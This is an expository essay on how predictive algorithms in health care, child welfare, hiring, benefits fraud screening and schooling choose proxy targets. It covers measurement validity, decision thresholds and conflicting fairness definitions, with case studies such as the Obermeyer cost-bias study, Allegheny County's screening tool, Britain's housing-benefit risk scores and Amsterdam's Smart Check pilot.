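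Suppose a school district wants its young people to leave school with good prospects. It first narrows this aim to a construct, the risk that a pupil will drop out. This leaves out pupils who stay to the end but learn little, as well as causes outside the pupil, such as a late bus. The district then checks its records, which contain marks, absences and enrolment dates, but nothing about why anyone left. Finally, an analyst has to define dropping out precisely enough for a computer to label every past pupil with a 1 or a 0, and picks "not enrolled on 1 October of the following year". This definition counts a pupil who moved to another district as a dropout and misses one who enrolled in September but stopped coming in November.

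None of these steps is careless, but each discards part of the original problem and favours one explanation of it, as Rittel and Webber said of poverty. Other definitions were available. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which reviews eight systems, notes that the target of Navigate, a program that flags students at risk, varies between institutions, from "enrollment until next fall" to "graduation at any point of time". A student who takes a year off to look after a parent counts as a failure under the first definition, even if they later graduate and so meet the second.

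Developers don't seem to discuss such choices much. In *AI for the Common Good?!*, Berendt (2018) proposed that they ask what the problem is and who defines it. She then looked at 99 contributions to recent conferences on AI and data science "for social good" and concluded that researchers were not asking these questions enough.

### How project teams settle on a question

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how a team chose what to predict. One of the two researchers spent six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

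Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Since dealers approve different people, the team planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. This plan required records of dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared.

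The company did have credit scores for about 10% of its leads, so the team tried to predict the scores of the rest. But these scores came as ranges, and different suppliers drew the ranges differently. The business analysts suggested predicting whether a person's score was above 500 instead, because market research, and to some extent word of mouth, indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved the chances of getting a loan. The best models did slightly better than a coin flip, and the company eventually halted the project.

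Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. The two versions of the question would have affected borrowers differently. Matching would have followed the dealers' existing preferences, including their prejudices, but would have given most people some chance of a loan. The cut-off would have excluded people with scores below 500, even where a dealer had lent to such people before, though it might also have led dealers to consider borrowers they used to ignore. It isn't obvious which is fairer, and the team never discussed it. They chose based on the available data, the cost of buying more and the needs of the business. This was one project at one firm, although Passi and Barocas saw much the same in the firm's other projects.

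Employers make a similar choice when they buy hiring software. In an example from Passi and Barocas, an employer wants personable sales staff but has no measure of "personable", so it defines a good employee as one with high sales, partly because sales are easy to monitor. HireVue's software screens job applicants, and Wang and colleagues list its construct as job performance and its target as success after joining the firm. Success at the firm is an imperfect measure of merit, because a new recruit's sales depend on the territory they get and a supervisor's rating depends on the supervisor. The firm also has no record of how the people it rejected would have done. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) discusses a cruder proxy for employee quality, past salary, which makes anyone whom earlier employers underpaid look like a worse worker.

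### Cost in place of illness

A proxy can do harm even when the forecast is perfect. In an invented example, two patients each have four chronic illnesses. One lives near a clinic and has medical costs of 5,000 dollars a year. The other loses a day's pay whenever she sees a doctor, so she goes less often and has costs of 3,000 dollars. A hospital offers extra nursing support to everyone whose predicted cost is above 4,000 dollars. Even if it predicts both costs exactly, only the first patient gets the support.

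The hospital spends 1,250 per illness on the first patient and 750 on the second. If those rates hold for other patients like them, a person with good access passes the cut-off with four illnesses, which cost 5,000, while a person with poor access needs six, which cost 4,500. Lowering the cut-off to 2,900 would include the second patient, but it would also include people with good access and three illnesses, who cost 3,750. People with poor access would therefore still need more illnesses to qualify.

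Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this pattern in one of the most widely used commercial health-risk tools in the United States. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. They use the scores to pick patients for programmes with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next.

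The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

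The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so a developer who compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases.

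To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Hospitals could not select patients this way, because it requires knowing how ill people turned out to be.

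To test a change a hospital could make, the researchers also trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the target. In the table, "avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of the top 3% who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
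| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected this way accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money. A hospital therefore has to decide how much weight to give savings and illness before it can choose the right target.

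The doctors made little difference to the share of Black patients in the programme. It was 19.2%, and would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from among those with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At the same scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than its White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

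### Testing a measure against its construct

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many of the harms people attribute to biased software come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure, and that developers could have caught some of them in advance. Social scientists have long tested for such mismatches by assessing a measure's reliability and validity.

A reliable measure gives similar results each time it is applied to something that has not changed. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. Rule-based systems also need to be checked for reliability. Britain's Universal Credit benefit counted a claimant's income over a rolling month, so someone who received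 £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. Repeating the calculation with the start of the month moved by a few days would have exposed the fault.

Validity concerns whether a measure captures the intended construct, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The weakest is face validity, which means only that the results look plausible. Medical cost has face validity as a measure of illness because sick people generally have higher medical costs. But it lacks content validity, which requires a measure to cover the construct and leave out other things, because cost also depends on access to care.

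Convergent validity means agreement with other trusted measures of the same construct. Sarah Wysocki, another teacher, got a low score from such a model although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all thought highly of her. A measure lacks discriminant validity when it tracks something it shouldn't. Only 18% of the patients the health tool selected were Black, which is lower than one would expect given how much worse Black Americans' health is on average. Predictive validity requires a measure to be related to relevant facts that did not go into it. The health tool fails here too, since Black and White patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy. The other two aspects are whether the measure supports well-founded hypotheses about the construct and what effects using the measure has.

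These are matters of degree, and a measure can pass a test for bad reasons. A score based on arrests will probably agree with other arrest-based scores, whatever the true pattern of crime. High accuracy doesn't show that a measure is sound either. Passi and Barocas point out that if the same faulty labels appear in the training and test data, nobody can tell from the results when the model is wrong. The framework has since spread beyond risk scores, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

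In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) want agencies to run such tests before deciding whether to build anything. They put validity ahead of fairness because it is hard to judge whether a model treats people fairly without knowing what it predicts. Their most practical suggestion is to ask officials what they would want to know from an oracle that could answer any question about the future. The officials then compare what they would want to know with the outcomes in their files, and work out for which people the two are likely to differ. Coston and colleagues outline this exercise using invented answers, and had not yet tried it with an agency. Their main example is screening reports of child abuse and neglect.

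### Removal in place of maltreatment

In that example, the oracle is asked whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. No agency has a record of that for every child, so Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, had to choose a substitute for its Allegheny Family Screening Tool to predict. The county has used the tool since August 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, county staff decide whether to investigate. The tool searches county records on the people involved, such as earlier reports, jail, juvenile probation and mental health services, and produces a score from 1 to 20. Staff consider the score alongside the report and don't have to follow it.

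*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the two models in the tool's first version. One estimated whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The other estimated whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Staff saw only the highest score that any child in the report received from either model. In the paper's example, the older of two children scores 12 for removal and 15 for another report, and the younger scores 7 and 11. The family's score is therefore 15, which reflects the chance that someone will call again about the older child. Erin Dalton, a deputy director in the county's human services department, told the Associated Press (2017) that there was "not a perfect predictor", and that the researchers had built the best model they could from the county's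 data.

Vaithianathan and colleagues give several reasons why the county dropped the second model in late 2018. High scores could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling about the same matter. Black children were more over-represented among initial reports than at any later stage, so a model that predicted reports would reproduce this disparity. Call screeners didn't think the high-scoring cases were the ones that needed investigating. And when the team compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the second model added nothing to the first.

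The tool now predicts only removal, which is closer to serious harm. But removal is a decision made by officials and judges, who can rarely make it in a case that nobody has investigated. For the second version, the developers could use only 45,801 of the 82,211 reports they had about individual children, because the county had not investigated the rest. They acknowledge that true rates of maltreatment are "very difficult, if not impossible, to determine", and that the model may be predicting how the child welfare system responds to a family.

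They tried to check this against hospital records. The odds of a later hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high for children with high-risk reports as for other children. For cancer, which served as a control because abuse doesn't cause it, the ratio was 1.23, too uncertain to distinguish from no link. This is evidence that the score reflects more than official habits, but the more detailed results weaken it. The ratio was 1.46 for injuries classed as abusive, and for all injuries it was 1.41 among Black children and 1.89 among the rest. Among children who were not Black, the cancer ratio was 1.68, clearly above 1, so the score may partly pick up poor health or frequent contact with hospitals. The check also misses neglect that never puts a child in hospital.

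The county's descriptions of the score differ. In a research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes it as the probability of safety issues so serious that a judge will order the child's removal. On its public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A parent who read only the web page would not learn that the model predicts a court's decision.

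### When a better target is available, and when it isn't

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude from the health case that biases of this kind "are fixable". Their evidence is good, and their conclusion is a fair reply to anyone who takes the study as proof that such software can't work. The fix required a different column of data and people who understood what the columns meant, but no new statistical method. Allegheny County also improved its tool by dropping a poor target.

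The health case was favourable because the hospital and the manufacturer could agree that they wanted to find sick people, and the files already contained diagnoses and laboratory results. Patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances to get a diagnosis, so a count of recorded conditions probably still understates illness among people with poor access to care. But it is a much better measure of illness than cost is.

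The files contain no equally close proxy for child maltreatment. Better records would help, and Obermeyer and colleagues recommend that organisations invest in them. But to learn what happens in the homes it doesn't investigate, a county would have to investigate them, and one purpose of the tool is to spare families needless investigations. The developers can look for a better proxy and check it against outside evidence, as they did with the injuries, but they can't measure how closely it matches actual maltreatment.

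When people disagree about what a system should predict, more data won't settle the disagreement. Passi and Barocas describe how American universities predict the discount that would persuade each applicant to enrol. A university could use $20,000 to cover one poor student's full tuition, or split it among four wealthier students who will pay the rest themselves, which can bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. A model can predict these discounts accurately. One critic replied that a university could instead look for the most diverse group of students who would reach a certain graduation rate. The two targets reflect different views of what financial aid is for, and admissions records can't show which view is right.

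Jacobs and Wallach think that many technical arguments about measures are really arguments about values, and that putting them in mathematical terms makes it harder for the people affected to join in. They ask developers to state which understanding of a disputed construct they have adopted, not to stop measuring it. Stating it at least gives people who hold a different understanding something definite to object to.

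## Weighing errors when people disagree about what is fair

Once an agency has chosen a target, its model produces a probability for each person, and someone must turn that into a yes or a no. Suppose a benefits office's model estimates a 30% chance that a claim is wrong. Checking a claim that turns out to be correct is a false alarm, or false positive, and leaving a wrong claim unchecked is a miss, or false negative. Two officials can agree on the 30% and still disagree about whether to check the claim, because one minds false alarms more than the other.

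### From a probability to a decision

Let $p$ be the probability that the claim is wrong, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. Correct decisions count as costing nothing. Checking does harm only if the claim was right, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Leaving the claim alone does harm only if it was wrong, so the expected cost of that is $p\,C_{FN}$. The office should check when

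$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$$

Adding $p\,C_{FP}$ to both sides and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If an official thinks a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1+4), or 0.2, and the official checks the claim with a 30% chance of being wrong. If another official thinks a false alarm is four times as bad, the threshold is 4/(4+1), or 0.8, and that official leaves the claim alone. Better data might show that the real chance was 35%, but that wouldn't settle their disagreement. No dataset shows how bad each error is. Benefit records can show how much money a typical wrong claim loses, but not how to weigh that money against a home visit to a family that did nothing wrong.

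The formula also assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities and that the office has enough staff to check every claim above the threshold. Real agencies often lack accurate scores or enough staff.

### What a wrongful review costs in Britain

Since 2020, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has sent local councils a monthly file with a risk score for every housing-benefit claim. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative*, a set of answers to councils' questions, says the model calculates these scores from facts such as the claimant's age, gender, savings, type of tenancy and number of dependants. DWP marked the 400,000 claims with the highest scores for review, and told councils with money left over to continue down the list. It therefore set the cut-off by number of cases, without stating how bad each kind of mistake would be.

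In a pilot, 64% of the claims that the model rated high-risk turned out to be wrong. Once the model was in use, the share was 37% in 2020–21, 34% in 2021–22 and 37% in 2022–23, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Over those three years, more than 200,000 people with correct claims were reviewed. The figures are official, but they became public only because a civil liberties group requested them under freedom of information law, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). They may also overstate the model's accuracy. According to DWP's answers, councils can count a review as successful when a claimant doesn't reply and loses the benefit, so some of the "wrong" claims may have belonged to people who never sent back a form.

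The reviews still saved £2.71 for each pound spent on them in 2021–22. Those that found nothing cost about £4.4 million, or roughly £22 each. At those rates, 100 reviews cost £2,200 and save about £5,960, a gain of £3,760. About 66 of the 100 claimants had done nothing wrong, so the reviews were worth doing if the trouble they caused each of those 66 people amounted to less than about £57.

Reasonable people could put that figure well above or well below £57. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* tells claimants that being selected doesn't mean they are under suspicion, but also that the council will suspend their claim if they don't complete the review within a month. A review that is just a form to one pensioner can cause another weeks of worry about the rent. The Guardian also quotes an inquiry by the information commissioner, who looked at 11 councils and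 found no evidence that such systems harmed claimants. The savings ratio leaves out the claimants' trouble, which in effect values it at zero.

DWP has since reduced the role of the score. Under its *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for the financial year ending March 2026* (2025), DWP funded 368,104 reviews and no longer required councils to follow the order of the scores, because most working-age claimants had moved to another benefit, leaving mainly pensioners. Under the *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026), DWP pays councils £30.13 a case to review all their standard pension-age claims, apart from one small category. Councils still receive the scores but choose the order of review themselves.

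### Why definitions of fairness conflict

The base rate is the share of people for whom the outcome occurs. If it differs between two groups, innocent members of one group will usually face more false alarms, even when an agency applies one threshold to everybody, which may seem like equal treatment. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity in 2017 that shows why.

Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $b$. The model misses a share $m$ of the true cases, so it finds $N\,b\,(1-m)$ of them. Its precision $v$ is the share of its flags that are right, so for every correct flag there are $(1-v)/v$ false ones. The false-positive rate is the number of false flags divided by the $N(1-b)$ people who should not have been flagged:

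$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

Suppose a model has a precision of 0.5 and a miss rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 claimants each. In group A, 10% of claims are wrong. The model flags 60 of the 100 wrong claims and 60 of the 900 correct ones, a false-positive rate of 6.7%. In group B, 20% of claims are wrong. The model flags 120 of the 200 wrong claims and 120 of the 800 correct ones, a false-positive rate of 15%. Someone with a correct claim is therefore more than twice as likely to face an investigation in group B, even though the model has the same precision and miss rate in both groups.

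The agency could require a false-positive rate of 6.7% in group B as well, but then one of the other two figures would have to change.

| | Precision | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 40% | 6.7% |
| Group B, same precision and miss rate as A | 50% | 40% | 15% |
| Group B, same miss rate and false-positive rate | 69% | 40% | 6.7% |
| Group B, same precision and false-positive rate | 50% | 73% | 6.7% |

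The third row requires a model that is better at telling group B's correct claims from its wrong ones. In the fourth row, the model misses 147 of group B's 200 wrong claims. All three figures can match only if the base rates are equal, the model makes no false alarms, or it never flags anybody. Checking everyone, as British councils now do with most pension-age claims, gives every group a false-positive rate of 100% and a miss rate of zero, but a larger share of checks is still wasted in group A than in group B.

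*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) recounts the dispute that made this conflict widely known, over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that sold the program, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both were broadly right about the numbers. Black defendants in the data had a higher recorded rate of reoffending, so an imperfect score that meant the same for both groups was bound to produce unequal error rates.

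The mathematics can't determine which kind of equality the courts owed defendants, or how much of the recorded difference came from policing. In an earlier textbook, Narayanan and his co-authors treat unequal error rates as a useful warning that the whole process may discriminate, not as a constraint that developers should program a model to satisfy.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these conflicts before it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) is the main account of a joint investigation of the project by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Caseworkers read every application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More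 than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

In 2019 the city began designing a model that would eventually take over the caseworkers' screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

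The city took many precautions, partly because a national algorithm had earlier contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits affair. It chose a type of model that shows how each input affects the score. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. Its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved. The city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of the effects on privacy and human rights. It also describes how, after a flag, one employee would check whether the case needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third would decide. Staff were trained not to trust the model too much.

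The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results under four definitions. In the table, a flag is wrong if the application did not warrant investigation.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
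| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, so the two groups could not have scored equally on every measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. The base rates are doubtful, because the city admitted that staff had used some subjective judgement in labelling the roughly 3,400 past investigations the model was trained on.

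In 2022 the city ran the model on past applications and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do, and found that they had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

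The developers corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had warranted investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in the last measure in the table grew substantially, as did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants that the city had not looked for.

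### The live pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others. It's unclear how closely anyone could compare the model with human reviewers during the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person also reviewed each application, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the old screening.

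The threshold probably explains the extra flags. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56, which by the formula would treat a false alarm as about 1.3 times as bad as a miss (0.56/0.44). But more than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants, so the model's scores are far too high for ordinary applicants. If half of the training cases but only 7% of real ones warrant investigation, the odds have to be multiplied by 7/93, which turns a score of 0.56 into a probability of about 9%. Flagging people at 9% treats a miss as about ten times as bad as a false alarm, which is the opposite of what the city intended. This calculation is rough because some of the caseworkers' flags were mistaken.

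The project team could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversed bias is harder to explain, and with so few applications some of it may have been chance. The team wanted another 12 months to find out. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the city's social policy, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that had shown such bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

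Applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back to the caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on their bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

### The objection that no correction could meet

The Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others, had opposed Smart Check long before the pilot. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age, but after six months the council withdrew. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that running every applicant through an algorithm was disproportionate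 because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because it felt too strongly about the benefits system and feared another scandal. That may be true, but the 3% figure is a serious argument. If it is right, about 97 of every 100 people the model scored had committed no fraud, and equalising the wrongful flags among them doesn't justify scoring them. But the figure leaves out honest mistakes, which the model was meant to catch and which can also put people in debt. So the council and the city were partly arguing about different problems.

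Procedural safeguards might not have changed the council's mind either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions.

### Whether written weights open the debate or close it

Some people favour formal models because a stated weight is easier to challenge than an official's hunch. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) examine the goal, options and constraints of an optimisation, and argue that setting them out makes hidden value judgements easier to identify and discuss. They also warn that formal models can hide such judgements. A model for setting a regulatory fine may reduce the fine to a single sum of money, which looks self-evident but leaves out the deliberation that produces fines and the question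 of who should control them.

Hatipoğlu stresses this danger more in *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles*. He thinks citizens who receive a score or a flag are shown a technical result, even though somebody made a political choice about whom to suspect. Narayanan thinks the language of fairness metrics can have the same effect. It lets advocates pursue redistribution as if it were a technical repair, although how strong the repair should be depends on people's values.

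The British case supports the first view up to a point. DWP told councils plainly that its measure of their performance counts only reductions in benefit, so a council that discovers it has been underpaying a pensioner gains nothing on it. DWP's reasons are that undetected reductions far exceed increases in number and value, and that combining the two would complicate the measure. Critics can dispute these reasons because DWP wrote them down, but they could not tell how often the model was wrong until Big Brother Watch obtained the figures.

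Disclosure seems to matter more than whether an agency uses a formula. Amsterdam immediately gave the reporters its code and documents and ran their tests on data it could not legally share, which allowed them to find the effect on parents. In other investigations, Lighthouse Reports had to fight for more than a year to get such material. Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's family benefits agency had never audited its model for bias. These models also had exact weights, but the weights could not inform public debate while nobody outside the agencies could examine them.

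The best evidence for formalising comes from Amsterdam, where the old screening had no written weights and the city measured its bias only when it needed something to compare the model with. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said its members had always called the old system discriminatory, but until then they had no figures from the city to support this.

The second view is more convincing about the choices people make before there is a formula. Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still have been detaining people for crimes they had not committed, and equal error rates don't resolve that objection. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council objected to the project itself. The city responded by changing the inputs, which the model could accommodate, and carried on with the project. Open Research Amsterdam,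 a platform for the city's research, lists the Participation Council's "valuable input" as an example of citizen participation. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. One of its members, Elisabeth IJmker, said that questions such as "What is bias?" belong to politics and can't go into a checkbox.

The model is not to blame for all of this. Until 2007 Amsterdam sent officials to the home of every welfare applicant without using an algorithm, and a city can ignore its critics with or without one. But when a project is organised around error rates, people tend to propose ways to improve those rates. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. No test of Smart Check could have led to that idea, because people who never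 apply don't appear in its data.

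## From a risk score to something that helps

Even a fair and accurate score only identifies who is at risk. An agency that wants fewer pupils to leave school early also has to help them stay, and a forecast of who will leave provides very little information about how to do that.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain the difference with two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds in the morning has to decide whether to take an umbrella. A good forecast is enough, because everybody knows what an umbrella does and carrying one doesn't affect the weather. A policymaker facing a drought has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance. A forecast doesn't help with that decision, because the policymaker needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

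One formula covers both decisions. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $X_0$ the action and $\pi(X_0, Y)$ the payoff. A little more of the action changes the payoff by

$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0} + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The first term is what the action is worth when the outcome stays as it is. An umbrella is useful only if it rains, so working out this term requires predicting $Y$. The second term is how much the outcome matters, multiplied by how much the action changes it. This term is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain. A rain dance is useful only if it brings rain, so its first term is zero and working out its value requires evidence about cause and effect.

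Kleinberg and colleagues think economists have neglected umbrella problems. Their main example is hip and knee replacement, which costs roughly $15,000 and takes months of painful recovery, so it makes little sense for a patient who will die within the year. They used older Americans' insurance claims to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after the operation. Overall, 4.2% died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk. In a simulation, giving that group's operations to other eligible patients at average risk avoided about 10,500 futile operations a year and freed $158 million for people who would benefit. It also postponed surgery for about 38,500 people who would have lived, which some doctors might reasonably refuse to do. But the forecast is clearly useful, because doctors already know what the operation achieves.

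The same article lists other umbrella problems, including predicting which young people are at the highest risk so that programmes can target them, but this example fits less well. A tutor is worth paying for mainly if tutoring makes a pupil more likely to stay at school, so nearly all of the payoff is in the second term. The forecast can help decide who gets a tutor, but only after somebody has found out whether tutoring works.

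### The best action on the list

An agency chooses from an option set, the list of actions open to it. Call the list $A$, and let $U(a)$ be how good the result would be if the agency took action $a$. For a person with record $x$, the best choice is

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; E[\,U(a) \mid x\,]$$

A better forecast changes the expected values and may change which action ranks highest, but it never adds an action to $A$. Even an official who knew the future exactly could do no better than pick the best action in $A$ for each person. If some action outside $A$ would achieve more, no improvement in the forecast can make up for leaving it out.

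Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils, of whom 100 will drop out without help. It has 100 tutoring places, and tutoring keeps 20% of the likely dropouts who receive it. The district used to run a bus to the outlying villages, and restoring it would keep 30% of all those who would otherwise drop out.

| What the school does | Would-be leavers it reaches | Pupils it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors 100 pupils at random | 10 | 2 |
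| Tutors 100 pupils picked by a score with 40% precision | 40 | 8 |
| Tutors exactly the 100 who would leave | 100 | 20 |
| Tutors all 1,000 pupils | 100 | 20 |
| Restores the bus | 100 | 30 |

The score is useful because it lets the school keep four times as many pupils with the same tutors. But even perfect prediction would keep only 20 pupils in school, as would tutoring everybody, because the limit is then how well tutoring works. The bus keeps 30 without any score. If the software can choose only between "tutor" and "don't tutor", it will never recommend the bus.

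The bus might cost far more than the tutors, in which case the school could be right to prefer tutoring. It could also do both. If the effects are independent, 70 pupils would still leave with the bus alone, and perfectly aimed tutoring would keep 14 of them. Together, the two would keep 44 pupils who would otherwise have left. But nobody makes these comparisons if the bus isn't on the list of options. A risk score can help someone think of it, since a counsellor reading the names of high-risk pupils may notice that many live in the same villages. A parent, a counsellor or perhaps a language model still has to add it to the list, though.

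### Who is at risk and who would benefit

The people most likely to have a bad outcome are not always those who would benefit most from help. In the working paper *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) want developers to include this difference when they set up the problem. A standard prediction project has only a record $X$ and an outcome $Y$. The paper adds the decision $D$ between them, and writes $Y(1)$ for the outcome if the person gets help and $Y(0)$ if not. An agency can then rank people by their risk without help, $E[Y(0) \mid X]$, or by how much difference help would make, $E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X]$.

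Ranking pupils by their risk of leaving school can produce a very different order from ranking them by how much tutoring would help. Suppose one group has a 90% chance of leaving because their families need them to earn money, and tutoring lowers this to 88%. Another group has a 40% chance because they are failing maths, and tutoring lowers it to 15%. A ranking by risk gives 100 tutoring places to the first group, which keeps two more pupils in school. Giving those places to the second group would keep 25 more.

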